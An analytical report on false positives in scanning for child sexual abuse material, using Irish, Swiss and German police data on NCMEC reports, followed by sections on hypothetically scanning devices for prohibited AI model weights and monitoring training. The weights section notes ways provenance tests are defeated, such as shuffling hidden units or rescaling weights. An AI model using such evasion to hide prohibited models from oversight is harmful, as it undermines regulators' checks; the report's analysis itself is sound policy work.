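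A low success rate for appeals is hard to interpret, because it may mean that most people who appeal really did share abuse material or that companies rarely change their minds. Google rejected Mark's appeals twice, the second time when it had a police report. Appeals also come late, since a company normally sends its report to NCMEC when it locks the account, and restoring the account doesn't undo a police search.

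None of the methods in the Commission's table would have counted Mark's case as an error, because Google's reviewers had confirmed the flag and both of his appeals failed.

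## What police in Ireland, Switzerland and Germany found in the reports

The San Francisco police concluded that Mark had committed no crime, so police would count his case as a mistake even though Google did not. Police assess a report after the company's reviewers do, and they apply their own country's law, so their figures can include errors that the companies never notice.

Irish police marked at least 11% of NCMEC's reports as not CSAM in 2020. Swiss police could not use 71% in 2022 because of what the files showed, and German police judged 48% not criminally relevant in 2024. NCMEC sends all three countries reports from largely the same US companies, so differences in law and counting probably explain much of the gap between these figures.

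### Ireland's 4,192 referrals

The Irish figures appear in ICCL's *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022). The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a human rights group, sent questions to the national police in March 2021 and got answers that October. NCMEC had sent Ireland 4,192 referrals in 2020, which the police's Online Child Exploitation Unit had sorted as follows:

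| Police category | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could not progress the IP address | 940 | 22.4% |
| Child Abuse Material | 852 | 20.3% |
| Below the threshold | 606 | 14.5% |
| Age undetermined | 506 | 12.1% |
| Not Child Abuse Material | 471 | 11.2% |
| Actionable | 409 | 9.8% |
| Viral | 333 | 7.9% |
| Self-generated | 75 | 1.8% |
| Total | 4,192 | 100% |

The police also reported 265 "completed" files, which were among the 409 actionable referrals, and 51 "adult" referrals. The eight rows add up to 4,192 without either number, so the unit apparently put each referral in only one category. If so, the 51 adult referrals are already counted in another row, probably among the 471.

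EDRi's *News from Ireland question effectiveness and lawfulness of online scanning* (2022) concluded from these figures that just 20% of the referrals were CSAM. That is probably too low. If each referral has only one category, the 852 referrals behind that figure don't include the 409 actionable ones, and police would hardly investigate lawful pictures. Together they make 1,261 referrals, or 30%. "Viral" presumably means abuse images that many people had shared, and "self-generated" means that young people had filmed themselves. Adding those two rows raises the share to 40%. Some of the 940 referrals with a useless IP address may also show real abuse.

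The 471 is also only a minimum for false positives. "Below the threshold" may mean that a picture wasn't explicit enough to be an offence, and in 506 cases officers couldn't tell whether the person was a minor. If all the pictures in both groups were lawful, 1,583 referrals, or 38%, would be wrong. ICCL asked the police to define their terms and was still waiting a year later. The share of false positives was therefore between 11% and 38%, provided that the other five rows contain only illegal material.

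ICCL describes the 471 referrals as innocuous and gives the example of children playing on a beach. The police's examples also include topless, nudist and adult content. Flagging adult pornography is as much an error for a CSAM scanner as flagging a beach photo, but the referrals were not all family holiday photos.

### What the police kept about people they had cleared

For every referral, including the 471, the Irish unit kept NCMEC's reference number, the date, the company's name, and the person's email address, screen name and IP address. The officer who answered ICCL wrote that, according to the force's data protection unit, there might be no legal basis for keeping the email address, screen name and IP address when the material was clearly not CSAM. Irish law lets police keep data that identifies somebody only as long as its purpose requires. The officer recommended a formal legal opinion,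 but a year later ICCL had not seen one.

The police defended the practice after ICCL published its findings, according to RTÉ's *Data Protection Commission asked to investigate garda data retention*. They said that only the specialist unit could open the database, which they kept separate from other police records. They also said that they created no crime record when they found no offence, so there was "no impact on any person referenced in that data". They wanted to keep the data to check their own decisions later and to use as intelligence if they received more information about the same person.

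Keeping the data for intelligence is hard to reconcile with the claim that it has no impact. A classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on similar photos, so a company may well report the same father twice. Officers would then find the first report in their database, which would make the second look more suspicious. Noting beside the first report that police had cleared him would reduce this risk, but the police did not tell ICCL whether they do this.

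It is also unclear whether the police kept the pictures. ICCL asked in November 2021 and had no answer when it published. Simon McGarr, a solicitor who runs a data protection consultancy, told RTÉ that the force was keeping family photographs indefinitely. The police spoke only of "original referral data", which could include the photographs. ICCL asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate.

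### Switzerland and the figure of 80%

According to the Swiss government (Bundesrat) report *Massnahmen zur Bekämpfung von sexueller Gewalt an Kindern im Internet* (2023), 71% of the reports that reached Switzerland in 2022 were not criminally relevant. The federal police office, fedpol, led the preparation of the government report. Some other accounts put the share at up to 80%.

Fedpol received 12,737 NCMEC reports that year. Its software first compares the files with a national collection of more than eight million files that police have already categorised. Staff review any file that isn't in the collection to decide whether it is illegal in Switzerland. If it is, they try to identify the suspect and write a report for the canton, the regional authority that investigates and prosecutes.

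About 71% of the reports failed the content check, and another 6% were unusable for technical reasons. Fedpol passed on 20% to the cantons. The remaining 3% may be cases in which the suspect lived abroad, since fedpol returns those to NCMEC. The 80% figure therefore probably covers every report that fedpol did not pass on, including reports of real abuse in which it couldn't identify anybody.

The 71% covers content that, according to the Bundesrat, fedpol could not identify as illegal under Swiss law. This can include pictures of people whose age nobody could establish, as well as lawful pictures. The most common cases were lawful pictures of people who look younger than they are, and modelling-contest-style pictures of minors that break no Swiss law.

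The share of useful reports has improved since 2015:

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from NCMEC | 2,082 | 9,167 | 7,852 | 7,176 | 12,737 |
| Reports from fedpol to the cantons | 177 | 612 | 1,166 | 1,399 | 2,055 |
| Second row as a share of the first | 8.5% | 6.7% | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.1% |

For 2022, the table gives 16.1% instead of 20%. Fedpol may have combined several NCMEC reports about one person into a single report to a canton, which would explain the difference. A member of the Swiss parliament said that only 10% of the reports in 2018 were criminally relevant, so the share that fedpol rejected fell from about 90% in 2018 to 71% in 2022. The Bundesrat says that detection algorithms have improved, though fedpol may also have become better at identifying suspects. The latest public Swiss breakdown seems to be for 2022.

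### Germany's 205,728 reports and 16,000 cases

Germany receives far more reports. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 from NCMEC in 2024, and 106,353 of them were criminally relevant under German law, according to the German interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025). The other 99,375, or 48.3%, were not. In 2023, the BKA received 180,287 reports and judged 89,336 relevant, so 50.4% were irrelevant.

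The additional reports were more likely to be relevant than the average report. Between the two years, the total grew by 25,441 and the number of relevant reports grew by 17,017, two-thirds of the total increase. Two years are too few to call this a trend.

According to the BKA's fact sheet *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte zum Nachteil von Kindern und Jugendlichen*, BKA staff first decide whether a report is criminally relevant. They then look for anything that could start an investigation, work out which police force is responsible, and pass the case to that force. The figure of 106,353 counts only reports that passed that first check, including reports that never reached an investigator.

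The BKA passed on far fewer cases than the number of reports it received. Its president, Holger Münch, said in August 2025 that it had forwarded cases to the authorities in Germany's 16 states 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. The ministry's press release omits this number. It is separate from the 16,354 cases of child sexual abuse that German police recorded in 2024, which include abuse that came to light in other ways.

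If each forwarded case came from one report, only 15% of the relevant reports reached a state police force. But Münch also said that a suspect is currently identified from 75% of leads. If he meant the relevant reports, the BKA would have identified somebody in about 80,000 of them, and the 16,000 cases would contain five reports each on average. That is plausible, because a person who uploads twenty illegal pictures on different days can generate twenty reports. Heise online doesn't explain how the two numbers fit together. Missing data can't explain the whole gap, since the 25% of leads without a suspect would be only about 27,000 reports.

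Münch and the interior minister presented the figures for 2025 on 21 July 2026. Recorded cases of sexual abuse of children under 14 rose to 17,126, according to DW's *Germany records rise in sexual violence against children* (2026). DW also writes that "child pornography" offences reached a record, but this seems to be true only of pictures of 14- to 17-year-olds. Those cases rose from 9,601 to 11,515, while cases involving pictures of younger children fell from 42,854 to 41,677, according to UBSKM's *PKS Jahresvergleich 2025* (2026), a table from the German government's commissioner on child sexual abuse. The DW article does not mention the number of NCMEC reports, and 2024 is the latest year with readily available figures on how many of those were relevant.

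In all three countries, far fewer cases reached an investigator than NCMEC had reported:

| | Ireland, 2020 | Switzerland, 2022 | Germany, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from NCMEC | 4,192 | 12,737 | 205,728 |
| Rejected because of the content | 11% to 38% | 71% | 48% |
| Actionable, or passed on for investigation | 409 (10%) | 2,055 (16%) | about 16,000 (8%) |

### Why lawful pictures reach the police

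Nobody checks a report against the law of the suspect's country until it arrives there, so a reviewer in California can follow the company's rules and still send the German police a picture that is legal in Germany.

German law treats a picture as child pornography if it shows sexual acts involving a child under 14, a fully or partly undressed child in a sexualised pose, or a child's bare genitals or buttocks in a sexually provocative way, according to a paper from the Deutscher Bundestag, Germany's parliament. Pictures of 14- to 17-year-olds come under a separate offence. An ordinary photo of a naked toddler in a paddling pool meets none of these conditions. A classifier built to find naked children can therefore work correctly and still produce reports that the BKA rejects.

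The rejected reports also include real mistakes by the software. Some are pictures of young-looking adults, one of the most common reasons for rejection in Switzerland, and others are false hash matches on files that nobody at the company opened. None of the three police forces publishes how many of its rejected reports were software mistakes. Some rejected reports may not come from scanning at all, because members of the public can also report suspicions to NCMEC.

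Switzerland and Ireland count reports with missing data separately. In Germany they presumably count as relevant, since the BKA judges the content before it looks for a suspect. But the BKA hasn't said how it classifies reports with no file attached or a file that won't open.

Police can also have little use for repeated reports of the same picture, even though each report is correct. The Irish police told ICCL that they see duplicates regularly but don't count them.

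A report can be criminally relevant even if the person reported doesn't deserve punishment. The German government's *Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder* (2025) gives the examples of a person whose phone automatically saved an illegal picture from a group chat, and a parent who finds such a picture on a child's phone and forwards it to the school as a warning. Both possess or distribute illegal material, so a report about them can be criminally relevant. Prosecutors have been able to drop these cases as minor only since a reform in 2024, because the law previously classed them as serious crimes.

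Many suspects are children. Aktion-tu-was, a German police prevention campaign, reports 30,813 suspects in 2024 for offences involving child abuse images on the internet or on digital devices. Of these, 13,353, or 43%, were under 18, and 6,047 were under 14 and therefore too young to be prosecuted in Germany. The interior ministry says children and teenagers often forward such pictures without realising it could be a crime. Not all of these suspects came to police attention through NCMEC, but a sizeable part of the 106,353 relevant reports may concern teenagers who sent pictures of themselves or passed on something from a class chat.

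### Why 48% is not a false positive rate

The BKA's 48% is the share of reports that were irrelevant, so it resembles one minus precision, not a false positive rate. But it covers the whole process, including the companies' reviewers, and some of the irrelevant reports were not mistakes by the software.

To turn it into a false positive rate, f, we would need the number of harmless items that companies scanned for users in Germany, which nobody has published. The table treats each of the 99,375 irrelevant reports as one wrongly flagged item and shows what f would be for three invented volumes:

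| Harmless items scanned for German users | False positive rate (f) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 billion | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 billion | about 1 in a million |

The same 48% is compatible with all three rates and with many others. These rates would include only the wrong flags that the companies' reviewers missed, so the software's own f would be higher. On the other hand, a report can contain several files, and some of the irrelevant reports began with a tip from the public.

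The formula for precision gives the same result. If 51.7% of flags are right, (1−π)f must equal πt × 48.3/51.7, or about 0.93πt. For rare material, the false positive rate f is therefore about 0.93 times the share of all items that are CSAM and get flagged. If that share were 1 in 370,000, as on Microsoft's services, a scanner with a false positive rate of about 1 in 400,000 would still produce nearly as many wrong reports as right ones.

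For the same reason, the police figures don't contradict the companies' much lower error ratios, such as Google's 0.54%. The BKA applies German law to what is left after the companies' own reviews, and it also receives reports of new pictures and of grooming, where mistakes are more likely. Google's reviewers could apply Google's rules correctly nearly every time, and the BKA could still reject half of the reports it receives from all companies combined.

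### How much police time the wrong reports take

EDRi argues that false reports keep police from investigating real abuse, and says the Dutch police have warned that they couldn't handle the number of reports they expect under the proposed EU law. NCMEC sent Germany 55,635 reports in 2020 and almost four times as many in 2024, about 560 a day. heise online writes that the number of reports already overwhelms BKA staff.

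Sorting out the irrelevant reports takes less time than their number suggests. If an officer needs ten minutes to reject each one, the 99,375 irrelevant reports of 2024 would take about 16,600 hours, or roughly ten full-time jobs at 1,600 hours a year. At an hour each, they would take 62 jobs. Either would be a real burden for a specialist unit, but for a country of more than 80 million people it isn't a strong reason to give up the relevant reports. Software can also recognise pictures that police have seen before, which spares officers from looking at the same abuse again.

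Investigating reports takes far more time than sorting them, because police have to trace the suspect, search a home and go through phones that may hold hundreds of thousands of pictures. Irrelevant reports should never get that far, so much of the pressure on investigators comes from correct reports. The 2,300 cases with hijacked accounts in North Rhine-Westphalia also add to that pressure, though they are not false positives.

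Swiss police had trouble keeping up even when they received far fewer reports. Swissinfo reported that an internal analysis had found police struggling with a backlog, and that various units had put all online child abuse cases on hold for several years because of local priorities. Fedpol replied that these findings covered 2015 to 2017 and were out of date. In those years, NCMEC sent Switzerland between 2,082 and 5,404 reports a year, less than half the number for 2022. In 2023, the Bundesrat still named a lack of staff as a problem.

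Reports with too little data also waste time, and better software won't prevent that. Münch expects police to identify suspects from 95% of leads instead of 75% if internet providers have to record which customer used which IP address and keep those records for three months. The German government was still trying to pass such a law in July 2026, according to DW. More of the correct reports would then lead to investigations, but providers would also store connection data about everyone in the country, nearly all of them innocent.

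### Whether 100,000 relevant reports a year justify the wrong ones

Every irrelevant report exposes somebody's private pictures or messages, and Germany received about 270 such reports a day in 2024. The number of people affected is smaller than the number of reports if some people were reported more than once. Most of these people probably never learn that the police had their names, unless the company also locks their account.

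The German government calls NCMEC a decisive actor in the fight against abuse images. Members of the AfD, a far-right opposition party, had asked the government what would happen if reports from the US stopped, and warned that German police would then solve markedly fewer cases. The government said it had no reason to expect this. Its main evidence that the reports are valuable is the number that were relevant, 106,353 in 2024.

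The BKA passed on only about 16,000 cases, so it would be an exaggeration to call these 106,353 usable leads. Still, 16,000 is large compared with the 52,455 cases involving sexual images of children and teenagers that German police recorded in 2024. If each forwarded case became one recorded case, NCMEC's reports would account for about 30% of the total. The real share could be higher, because searching one suspect's phone often leads to other suspects, or lower, if state police dropped many of the cases.

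Other sources of leads can be far more precise. Swiss police also monitor file-sharing networks, where users offer files to strangers, for illegal files. This doesn't require scanning private messages. In 2022, the monitoring produced 154 reports to the cantons. According to the Bundesrat, these led to 120 criminal proceedings and about 130 house searches, which police had carried out or were preparing. In seven cases, investigators found that the suspect had also abused children and made illegal material himself.

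The monitoring produced few cases, however. In the same year, fedpol sent the cantons 2,055 reports that came from NCMEC. If only one in 17 led to criminal proceedings, they produced as many proceedings as the monitoring did. The monitoring also finds only people who share files on those networks, so it would miss an adult who asks a twelve-year-old for pictures in a chat.

Reports from the public are no more precise than those from scanning. Fedpol receives about 300 a month through an online form for reporting illegal pornography. Only 39% concern child abuse, and only a small part of those concern anything illegal. People mostly use the form to report websites they have come across, so a mistaken report doesn't put a family's private photos in front of the police, as a mistaken report from scanning can.

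Child-protection groups care most about how many abused children police find through the reports, and none of the three countries publishes that number. German police recorded 18,085 victims of child sexual abuse in 2024 but did not say how many they found through NCMEC. NCMEC's 2021 figure for potential new victims can't be used instead, because it includes the sons of the two fathers whom Google wrongly reported.

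A count of this kind would probably also miss some of the benefit. Leonie Kirschstein, a psychologist who counsels abused children in Cologne, told DW that many of the cases she sees never reach the police, especially when the children are very young. A picture that the abuser uploads may be the only evidence anybody outside the home sees. Even if only a few hundred of Germany's 16,000 cases led police to a child like this, many people would accept the other harms of scanning. Neither EDRi's 20% nor the BKA's 48% measures how many cases did.

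### From a report to a conviction

The available figures don't show how many reports end in a conviction. The Irish unit told ICCL that it doesn't keep figures on prosecutions or convictions. Fedpol doesn't know exactly how many proceedings the cantons open after its reports. In Germany, police statistics stop when a case goes to the prosecutors, whose own statistics generally aren't broken down by offence, according to the federal government.

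In September 2026, Rupp, Jünger and other AfD members of the German parliament asked how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, house searches, charges or convictions (*Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*). The government does not appear to have published an answer. Its reply from the previous year suggests it may not have the numbers for charges and convictions.

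Even with good conviction figures, a low rate would not prove that the scanning was inaccurate. Prosecutors may drop a case against a 15-year-old who forwarded a picture, although the software, the reviewer and the police were all right about what it showed. The conviction rate, however high, would also not show what happened to the people in reports that police had already rejected.

The police could track the outcomes of reports much further than they do now. NCMEC gives each report a number, and the Irish police keep that number for every referral they receive. If prosecutors and courts recorded it too, a government could publish each year how many reports had led to a search, a conviction or the discovery of an abused child. This would require only the report numbers, so police could delete the names and email addresses of people they had cleared.

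## What error rates would mean for scanning devices for prohibited model weights

No government or company appears to have proposed scanning people's phones and computers for prohibited AI models. Such a scan would look for a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with the files can copy and run. As with scans for CSAM, nearly all the files checked would be harmless. Whether a match is an offence could also depend on who owns the computer, because a researcher might have permission to keep a model that is illegal for everyone else.

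Existing proposals concern the publication of weights. *Policy Approaches*, from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), mentions that an agency could review model licences before release. It also reports the argument that restricting models trained on biological data could make biological weapons harder to build. However, NTIA (2024) recommended that the US government watch for risks and not restrict the weights of the systems then available. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also calls for the government to assess the risks of models with published weights, which would not involve searching anyone's device.

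If a government banned a model after its weights were published, it would have trouble finding the copies. NTIA points out that developers who publish weights can't withdraw access to them and can't see what users do with them. In *AI Goes Off the Grid*, Sokhansanj writes that such models now run on personal computers, where regulators can't see them. Scanning people's devices would be one of the few ways to look for them.

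### Exact copies and altered ones

A cryptographic hash would almost never produce a mistaken match. If software compared 20 billion files with a million listed 256-bit hashes, the chance of one or more accidental matches would be less than 1 in 10⁶⁰. But hash matching would find only exact copies, and people often alter weights. They fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, compress it by storing each number less precisely, merge it with another model, or convert it for use with different software.

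For *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 455 popular models from the sharing platform Hugging Face. Of these, 78 were original models and 377 were derived from others. A list of the 78 originals' hashes would have matched none of the derived models. An authority could add each altered version to the list as it turned up, as child-protection organisations do with images, but it is easy to make another. *FNF* (2026) describes how to reorder or rescale a model's internal numbers without changing its answers.

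### Testing whether one model derives from another

To recognise altered versions of a prohibited model, a scanner would need a similarity test, which can produce wrong matches. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the weights themselves. It uses the order of a model's hidden units, the small calculating elements that number in the thousands in each layer. Training starts from random numbers, so unit 17 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 17 than any other unit in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but keeps them in the same order.

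The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. It then measures how close the result comes to pairing 1 with 1, 2 with 2 and so on:

**r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1))**

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair. If there are five units and only the last two have swapped places, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. With thousands of units, unrelated models should have an r close to 0. The test converts each layer's r into a p-value, the chance that two independently trained models would match at least this well by accident. It then combines the p-values of all the layers.

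This lets the operator of a scanner choose the false positive rate f in advance. If the scanner flags a file whenever p is below 1 in 100,000, it will wrongly flag one unrelated model in 100,000 for each entry on its list. With 1,000 prohibited models on the list, the cut-off would have to be 1 in 100 million to keep f at 1 in 100,000. The calculation assumes that the developer of the prohibited model used an ordinary training method, which treats all hidden units alike. The model on the device can have been trained in any way, so the scanner can check strangers' files without knowing how their models were trained.

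Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama-7B. All 69 related pairs had p-values of practically zero. One of the related models was Llemma, made by training Llama 2 further on 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 originally. The gap between related and unrelated pairs was so wide that a very strict cut-off would miss hardly any of these derived models.

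However, anyone can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version that matches the units twice, using two different measurements of their activity, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling changes both matchings in the same way, so the test still works, and it also works for models with different architectures. But its results are not exact p-values. They behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs of models, which are far too few to show how often unrelated models would get a result below 1 in 100,000.

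Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points and compared them at four stages. They report no false positives, although the second version gave a p-value of 0.027 at the last stage, which a scanner with a cut-off of 0.05 would have flagged. This is not surprising, because four independent p-values would include one that low about 10% of the time. A cut-off of 0.05 would be too high for scanning billions of files.

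### Comparing what models write

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether one model derives from another by comparing their outputs, so they don't need the weights. They give both models the same 3,000 unfinished sentences and count how often both choose the same next token. They conclude that one model derives from the other only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspect model agrees with any of a group of control models.

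On two collections with over 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the test's positive results were correct (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. The researchers give no false positive rate. In the larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were derived from another, so a precision of 90% there doesn't suggest similar precision on personal devices, where prohibited models would be extremely rare.

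Using more sentences made wrong matches more common. When the researchers went from 500 to 2,000 sentences on the larger collection, the share of derived models found rose from 56% to 77%, but precision fell from 95% to 92%. With more sentences, the test can detect weaker similarities, including those between models that merely learned from similar data. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two medical models that produce similar answers because they do the same job.

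The error rate also depends on the control models. If they are all general-purpose models, two unrelated programming models will look suspiciously alike by comparison. With only four randomly chosen control models, precision on the larger collection fell below 10%. A scanner would need suitable controls for every kind of model people might have, and it would have to run each model on its owner's device to get its answers.

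Qiu and colleagues found that older methods make more wrong matches as the list of possible parent models grows, as also happens with lists of images. Their own method, which judges the whole list together, kept its precision above 97% in a test with 100 models that had a parent on the list and 100 that didn't. Because half of the models had a listed parent, that precision is compatible with a false positive rate of about 3%. The method estimates probabilities from 1,000 random reshufflings, so it can't measure any below 1 in 1,000, and a stricter setting would need more computation.

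### How little the tests can prove about f

Other researchers report perfect or nearly perfect results. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models refuse requests and assigned all 76 derived models to the correct one of six families. However, all 76 did belong to one of those families, and the method always chose the most similar family, so it would have assigned an unrelated model to one too. The researchers separately compared eight independently trained models and found almost no similarity.

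*modelDNA* (2026), a tool that compares samples of models' weights, produced no false positives on unrelated artificial test models with the same architecture. Its test collection of real models contains 107 pairs from different families.

Even a test with no errors would not rule out a high f if it used few unrelated pairs. The table shows the highest false positive rate compatible with no errors, at 95% confidence and assuming the pairs are independent.

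| Collection | Unrelated pairs | Highest f compatible with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* | 28 | 10% |
| *modelDNA*, real models | 107 | 2.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 141 | 2.1% |

To show that f is below 1 in 100,000, researchers would need to test about 300,000 pairs of unrelated models without an error. That would take around 780 independently trained models, ten times the 78 originals that Qiu and colleagues collected. Because the pairs would share models, they would be weaker evidence than 300,000 independent pairs. The first test by Zhu and colleagues doesn't need such a count because its f can be derived mathematically, but shuffling the units defeats it.

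### Relatives of a prohibited model

Wrong matches are most likely between models that share an ancestor. Suppose somebody fine-tunes Llama 2 to give instructions for making a biological weapon, and a government prohibits the result. Millions of people may have other versions of Llama 2 that help them write code or solve math problems. All these versions inherited their hidden units from the same parent, so the test by Zhu and colleagues would find that each is related to the prohibited model. The researchers say their test doesn't distinguish a shared ancestor from direct descent.

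The test would correctly show that the models are related, but a scanner that treated this as proof of a prohibited model would be wrong about nearly every owner. A cut-off of 1 in 100,000 wouldn't help, because that rate applies only to unrelated models. To tell related models apart, the scanner would have to measure how closely they are related. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) attempts something similar to catch people who falsely claim that a model derives from theirs, for example by presenting its grandparent as its parent. But the examiner in that scheme knows how the disputed model was trained, which a scanner wouldn't know.

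A crude measure of similarity can also cause errors when unrelated models have similar architectures. *FNF* reports that a common measure called CKA, which compares activity inside two models, gives high scores to clearly unrelated models. CKA also failed to link Solar-10.7B to Mistral-7B, the model whose weights it was built from. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) likewise argues that a few summary statistics about the weights are often not enough to distinguish models.

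To find heavily altered models, a scanner would need a lenient threshold. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several similarity measures on versions of Llama 2 that developers had made smaller by removing parts. On one measure, these versions showed almost no similarity to the original, and on another they scored below 0.58, where 1 means identical. A scanner using the second measure would have to set its threshold below 0.58 to find these models, and would then also flag any unrelated model that scored above the threshold.

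### One billion devices

Suppose a scanner checks 1 billion devices, each with 20 files large enough to contain a model. Suppose also that 10,000 of the devices hold one prohibited model each, that the scanner finds them all, and that its false positive rate per file, f, is 1 in 100,000. The scanner would wrongly flag 200,000 of the 20 billion files, so only 10,000 of its 210,000 flags, or 4.8%, would be correct. By comparison, German police judged about half of NCMEC's reports relevant.

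The table varies f and the number of devices with a prohibited model. The last three columns show precision.

| Assumed f | Wrong flags | 1,000 devices | 10,000 devices | 1 million devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 million | 0.0005% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 million | 0.05% | 0.5% | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 83% |
| 1 in a million | 20,000 | 4.8% | 33% | 98% |
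| 1 in 100 million | 200 | 83% | 98% | 99.98% |

With 10,000 prohibited copies, f would have to be 1 in 2 million for half the flags to be right. If half the owners encrypted their files or kept them on a disconnected drive, the scan would miss those copies, and precision at an f of 1 in 100,000 would fall from 4.8% to 2.4%.

The scanner could first skip videos, games and backups, since software can usually tell from a file's structure whether it holds model weights. If one large file in 100 is a model, 200 million files remain. At an f of 1 in 100,000, the scanner would wrongly flag 2,000 of them, and its precision would be 83%. These figures hold only if 1 in 100,000 is the error rate for model files. If it is an average over all large files, and most of the errors are on models, skipping the other files would prevent few errors.

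The errors would also cluster, because many people download the same files. Suppose the 20 billion files are copies of 1 million different ones. With an f of 1 in 100,000, the scanner would wrongly flag ten of these, and if each had 20,000 copies, that would produce 200,000 wrong flags. But if one of the ten was a model that a phone maker had installed on 50 million phones, it would produce 50 million wrong flags on the first day. The operator could correct that mistake quickly by adding the file's cryptographic hash to a list of lawful models. It couldn't do this in advance for models that people had fine-tuned at home, because each of those has its own hash.

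### False alarms in antivirus software

Antivirus software already searches ordinary computers for rare harmful files, and independent laboratories measure its mistakes. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026* (2026) tested 20 products with 10,000 recent samples of malicious software. The laboratory also ran each product on a set of harmless files.

*Details of False Alarms* (AV-Comparatives, 2026) reports that every product flagged some of the harmless files. Kaspersky had two false alarms, Microsoft three and Panda 54, and half of the products had fewer than ten. AV-Comparatives doesn't state how many harmless files it used, so nobody can calculate the false positive rates. If it used 100,000, for example, the rates would range from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 1,850, all higher than the 1 in 100,000 assumed for the billion devices. The comparison is rough, because AV-Comparatives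 counts several false alarms within one application as one.

Different products often made the same mistake. Fifteen of the 20 flagged a harmless program called Thinkgrinder. Some products share a detection engine, and AV-Comparatives complains that companies increasingly treat a file as malicious because other companies' products do. If a second scanner also flagged a file as a prohibited model, its result would therefore be weak confirmation unless it worked differently from the first.

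The laboratory also expects few false alarms on very popular files, since companies usually list these as safe or fix the error quickly. The makers of a scanner for model weights could do the same. The scanner's task would be easier in one respect, because it would start from a list of known models, while antivirus software is also meant to recognise malicious programs that nobody has catalogued. But each error would do more harm if the scanner reported people to the police, whereas an antivirus error usually blocks a program that the owner can restore.

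A scanner that has no false positives in a test could produce many at scale. The antivirus company Emsisoft (2026) says its product wrongly flagged none of 100,000 harmless program files in another test that month. The true false positive rate could still be as high as 1 in 33,000, which would mean 600,000 wrong flags on 20 billion files.

### When a correct match is a wrong accusation

Suppose a government prohibits a model but lets its developer, a few universities and a public testing institute keep it. Their copies would be identical to everyone else's, so a scanner using cryptographic hashes would flag them too. If 2,000 of the 10,000 devices with the model belonged to people with permission, one in five accusations would be wrong even though the scanner had made no technical error. These matches count as false positives only if the target is illegal possession rather than the file itself.

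A list of permitted devices would solve part of the problem, though somebody would have to update it whenever researchers changed jobs or bought new laptops. The developer could also give each licensee's file a different hash by changing a few unimportant digits in it. A scanner could then recognise licensed copies, and if one turned up on a stranger's computer, the authorities would know which licensee it came from. The similarity test would still flag any version a licensed researcher had fine-tuned.

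The timing of a ban would create further wrong accusations. If a million people downloaded a model while it was legal, they would all have a prohibited file on the day the ban took effect. In the table, a million copies give a precision of 83% at an f of 1 in 100,000, much better than 4.8%. But many of the correct flags would be for people who had forgotten about the file or never heard of the ban. Others might have installed a photo editor or a game without knowing it contained a model. A law could require intent or allow time to delete old copies, but the software couldn't determine from the file whether the owner had meant to keep it.

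### Reviewing a file full of numbers

A reviewer can often recognise a mistaken image match in seconds, but nobody can recognise a mistaken match by looking at model weights. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a prohibited model looks the same as a lawful one to a human reader. The file's name and description may help, but anyone can change them.

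To check a flag, a reviewer would have to repeat the similarity test more thoroughly, run the model, or ask the owner where the model came from. If this took an hour per flag, the 210,000 flags in the example would need about 130 full-time reviewers for a year. One person could check the same number of images in about four months, at ten seconds each. Reviewers would have much less work if most flags were for copies of the same few files, since they would have to examine each file only once.

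Reviewing model weights has some advantages over reviewing images. Whether one model derives from another is a question of fact that reviewers can answer from training records or a download link, whereas two reviewers may never agree on whether a person in a photo is 17 or 19. Looking at a copy of a public model also reveals less about its owner than looking at family photos does. That isn't true of every file, because somebody may have fine-tuned a model on their diary, their patients' records or their employer's secrets.

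Researchers who develop these tests don't treat a match as proof. Qiu and colleagues describe such tools as a first screening before closer checks, for example by an expert. *DistDNA* (2026), which identifies models by their answers, warns that a false match can cause legal harm, especially when the model's true origin isn't among the candidates. It recommends requiring documents or evidence from the weights before any serious consequences, and giving people a way to contest the result. Someone with a home-made model could find it difficult to contest a match, because the best evidence would be training records, which hobbyists have little reason to keep.

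## What error rates would mean for monitoring devices for AI training

A scan for prohibited weights can only find a model that already exists. To stop people from training one, a government would have to monitor processors during training. Researchers have built software for this, mainly for data centres, and in tests it is right about 97% or 98% of the time. That would be far too inaccurate for monitoring hundreds of millions of home computers, which the main proposals for limiting AI training do not cover.

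### Recognising training from the outside

A monitor has no list of known files to compare with, so it has to rely on indirect signs, such as the workload, memory use and power use of the graphics processor (GPU, the chip that does most AI work) and the amount of data it sends and receives. The monitor also has to test each device repeatedly, because a computer that is idle at noon may be training a model an hour later.

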